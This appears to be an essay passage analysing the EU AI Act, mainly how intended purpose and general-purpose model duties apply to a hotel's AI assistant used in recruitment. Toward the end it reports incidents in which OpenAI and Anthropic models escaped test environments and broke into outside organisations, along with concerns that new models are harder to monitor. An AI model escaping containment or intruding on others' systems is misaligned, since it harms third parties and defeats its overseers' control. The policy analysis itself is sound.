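France, Germany and Italy resisted binding duties for models that autumn. The negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023, after a session that Gstrein and colleagues say lasted 36 hours. The negotiators dropped the term "foundation model" and wrote a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, Chapter V, alongside the rules for systems. Article 3(66) of the Act also defines a general-purpose AI *system* as one that is built on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. The hotel's assistant is a general-purpose system, and the weights it runs on are a general-purpose model.

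Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform downstream companies, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of some open-weight models have lighter duties. *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft from the last days of the negotiations, already contained a partial exemption for models whose weights, architecture and usage information were public. The final Act does not extend the exemption to models with "systemic risk".

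Article 55 additionally requires providers of those models to evaluate them, including by having testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Providers must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to judge directly, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. The provider must tell the Commission when a model passes this threshold, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

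The IAEA's eight-kilogram figure is fixed, while the Act's definition compares each model with the best ones. If the definition is read literally, a model could stop meeting it when better models appear, even if it could still help an attacker as much as when it was released. The computing threshold partly makes up for this, since the amount of computing used to train the older model does not fall.

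None of the duties in Chapter V specifically concerns hiring, so the hotel's applicants still depend on the rules for systems, which still depend on purpose. Article 25 closes the gap in the 2021 proposal. If a company changes the intended purpose of any system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk, the company takes on the provider's duties. The hotel chain could thus become the provider of a recruitment system by uploading CVs to the assistant. It would then need technical documentation for software whose inner workings it has never seen. The same article lets the assistant's original provider withhold its documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn the assistant into a high-risk system.

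These duties can also depend on the individual request. If the manager had asked only for the CVs to be put into a common format, they might not have applied to the chain, because Article 6(3) exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task. Ranking the applicants would not qualify for that exemption.

### What a general assistant is for

The final Act did not settle what the intended purpose of a general assistant is. A provider that advertises help with anything includes every use without specifying one. The Commission proposed an answer in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026.

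If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not "consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses", the European Commission will treat the high-risk uses as intended, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising encourage the banned use. The provider has to describe the limits clearly, concretely and consistently in all its materials.

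If the provider advertised the assistant on its website as help "for every team" and showed a personnel manager drawing up a shortlist, the assistant would be high-risk under the draft guidelines, even if page 14 of the terms forbade use in recruitment. The provider would then have to meet the requirements. If every document excluded recruitment and the website showed somebody writing a menu, the provider would probably not have to meet them, at least for hiring, and responsibility would move to the hotel chain.

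The Commission's draft uses capability to extend the reach of the AI Act, whereas the Court of Justice used it in the wristbands case to limit the reach of medical device law. Under the draft, if the assistant can rank applicants and its provider has not ruled this out, ranking applicants becomes one of its purposes. This approach is sensible because the provider no longer gains by being vague. It also revives much of the Council's Article 4c from 2022.

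However, it strains the wording of the Act. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose, but under the draft guidelines a foreseeable use can fall inside that purpose unless the provider excludes it. The guidelines would not be binding even in final form, and the Court of Justice could read the definition more narrowly.

Providers could also easily avoid the high-risk category by writing "not for recruitment" in every document and ruling out the other uses in Annex III the same way. The statement of purpose would then be legally sound but almost useless for predicting what customers will do. Each provider also classifies its own system first, under the supervision of national authorities, who may have to review the advertising for a great many assistants.

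The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final text by early December 2026. It is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle whether a manager who ignores the terms of service has changed the assistant's purpose or merely misused it. That distinction determines whether anyone has to check that the assistant is fit to screen applicants.

### The rules that wait and the rules in force

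The hotel chain has time to find out, because in mid-2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the start of the rules for uses in Annex III, including recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the rules begin will generally come under them only if their design later changes significantly. Until the recruitment rules apply to the assistant, an applicant it wrongly rejects has to rely on older laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

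If the employer were a city council instead of a hotel chain, it would also have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The Commission is consulting on a form for these assessments until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The delay is weak evidence against sorting by purpose, because it had other causes. One was a lack of technical standards, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows an official standard. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for standards on high-risk systems, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first, on quality management, in October 2026.

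The same amending law added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, such as "nudification" apps. The ban takes effect in December 2026 and brings the number of prohibited practices to nine, by the European Commission's count. Its addition suggests that lawmakers still had faith in regulating AI by use.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler says that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs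 d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported at the time that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. They went to more than thirty companies, according to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

In October the Commission's questions turned to particular incidents. During the summer, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An Anthropic model had reached the internet during testing and broken into three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarising Euronews reporting. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since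 changed, Uuk reports. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's sources, and might open them that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a fine can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

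It is uncertain how far the Act covers the two incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, and both incidents occurred during tests. Stanciuc reports that lawyers questioned the Act's reach for this reason, while Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that companies might not have to report future ones.

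Lawmakers wrote Chapter V so that a developer's duties would not depend on a model's declared purpose, but they made an exception that depends on what the developer is doing with the model. The exception comes from product law, where duties begin when a product reaches the market. This approach works poorly for a model that can break into another company's computers before anyone has bought it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, a country without nuclear weapons can't keep its plutonium from inspectors by saying it is only for research.

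Enforcement also depends heavily on what companies report about themselves. In an open letter described by Uuk, civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained about this and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, for example about computing and test results. The IAEA also starts from declarations, but its inspectors then measure the material.

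### American definitions

American rules on advanced models have mostly been based on computing power or capability. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the term "dual-use foundation model" for large, broadly applicable models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Models with safeguards against such uses were still covered. As an interim measure, the order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

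California's 2025 law, SB 53, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Huxiu notes that the total includes computing for later retraining, and that an Illinois law lists development among the activities it covers. In both states, though, the main disclosure duties begin when a developer deploys a model, so these laws may also be slow to cover a model still in testing.

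With definitions like these, officials don't have to infer a provider's intentions from its advertisements. But the definitions wouldn't help someone turned down by an American hotel chain on an AI assistant's advice, because a model doesn't have to be especially powerful to produce a biased ranking.

### Whose purpose counts

When a government declares that its reprocessing plant is for electricity, it makes a promise about its own conduct. If it later puts the plutonium into a bomb, it has broken that promise and is clearly responsible. But when the provider of an AI assistant states the assistant's purpose, it is predicting what other people will do, so it can be sincere, never change its mind, and still be wrong about how the hotel chain will use the assistant.

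Nuclear suppliers asked buyers how they would use the technology. Canada, for example, made India promise to use the CIRUS reactor peacefully. The AI Act instead defines a system's intended purpose by the seller's description of it, including in sales materials. That is reasonable for a heart monitor, but the less a product's design limits its use, the less a regulator can learn from the manufacturer's intentions about what the customer will do with it.

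Ford's worry that a purpose may change over time has to be adapted for AI, because different people use a general-purpose model for different purposes from the first day. Even an honest provider's declaration of purpose is therefore weaker evidence than a government's.

Because the provider and the user are separate, regulators also have a second party to deal with, which they lack when a government misuses its own plutonium. The hotel chain has an address, personnel records and hundreds of rejected applicants who may complain. A regulator can find out what the chain used the assistant for and hold it to Article 25, provided that the Commission's guidelines make clear when the article applies. An anonymous attacker would ignore the duties that come with changing a system's purpose. The regulator could then reach only the model's provider, whose statement that the model is not for attacks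 would not help.

The incidents of summer 2026 apparently involved no malicious customer. A regulator could not have foreseen the break-ins from either the provider's purpose or a customer's. The duties in Article 55 to evaluate a model, secure it and report serious incidents address such a case directly, if they apply before release.

Before the Act became law, intended purpose had already failed as the sole basis for regulating general-purpose AI. The Council first concluded that such systems had no intended purpose and therefore no duties. It then tried to apply high-risk requirements based on everything a customer might do with them, leaving the details for later. Neither approach survived as the main solution. The negotiators instead created separate duties for models, which apply whatever the provider intends, and kept intended purpose as a basis for regulating systems. The briefing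 by the European Parliament's research service similarly describes the Act as regulating systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

Those added duties are light by nuclear standards. A company needs no licence to train a model in the EU, and Chapter V does not restrict who may buy one. Lawmakers found that they could not learn enough about models from their intended purpose, but they responded by requiring testing, documentation and reporting, and kept use-based rules for decisions about jobs, exams and loans. It is still unknown how well sorting by purpose works for those decisions, because no regulator can enforce the recruitment rules against the assistant's provider or the hotel chain before December 2027.
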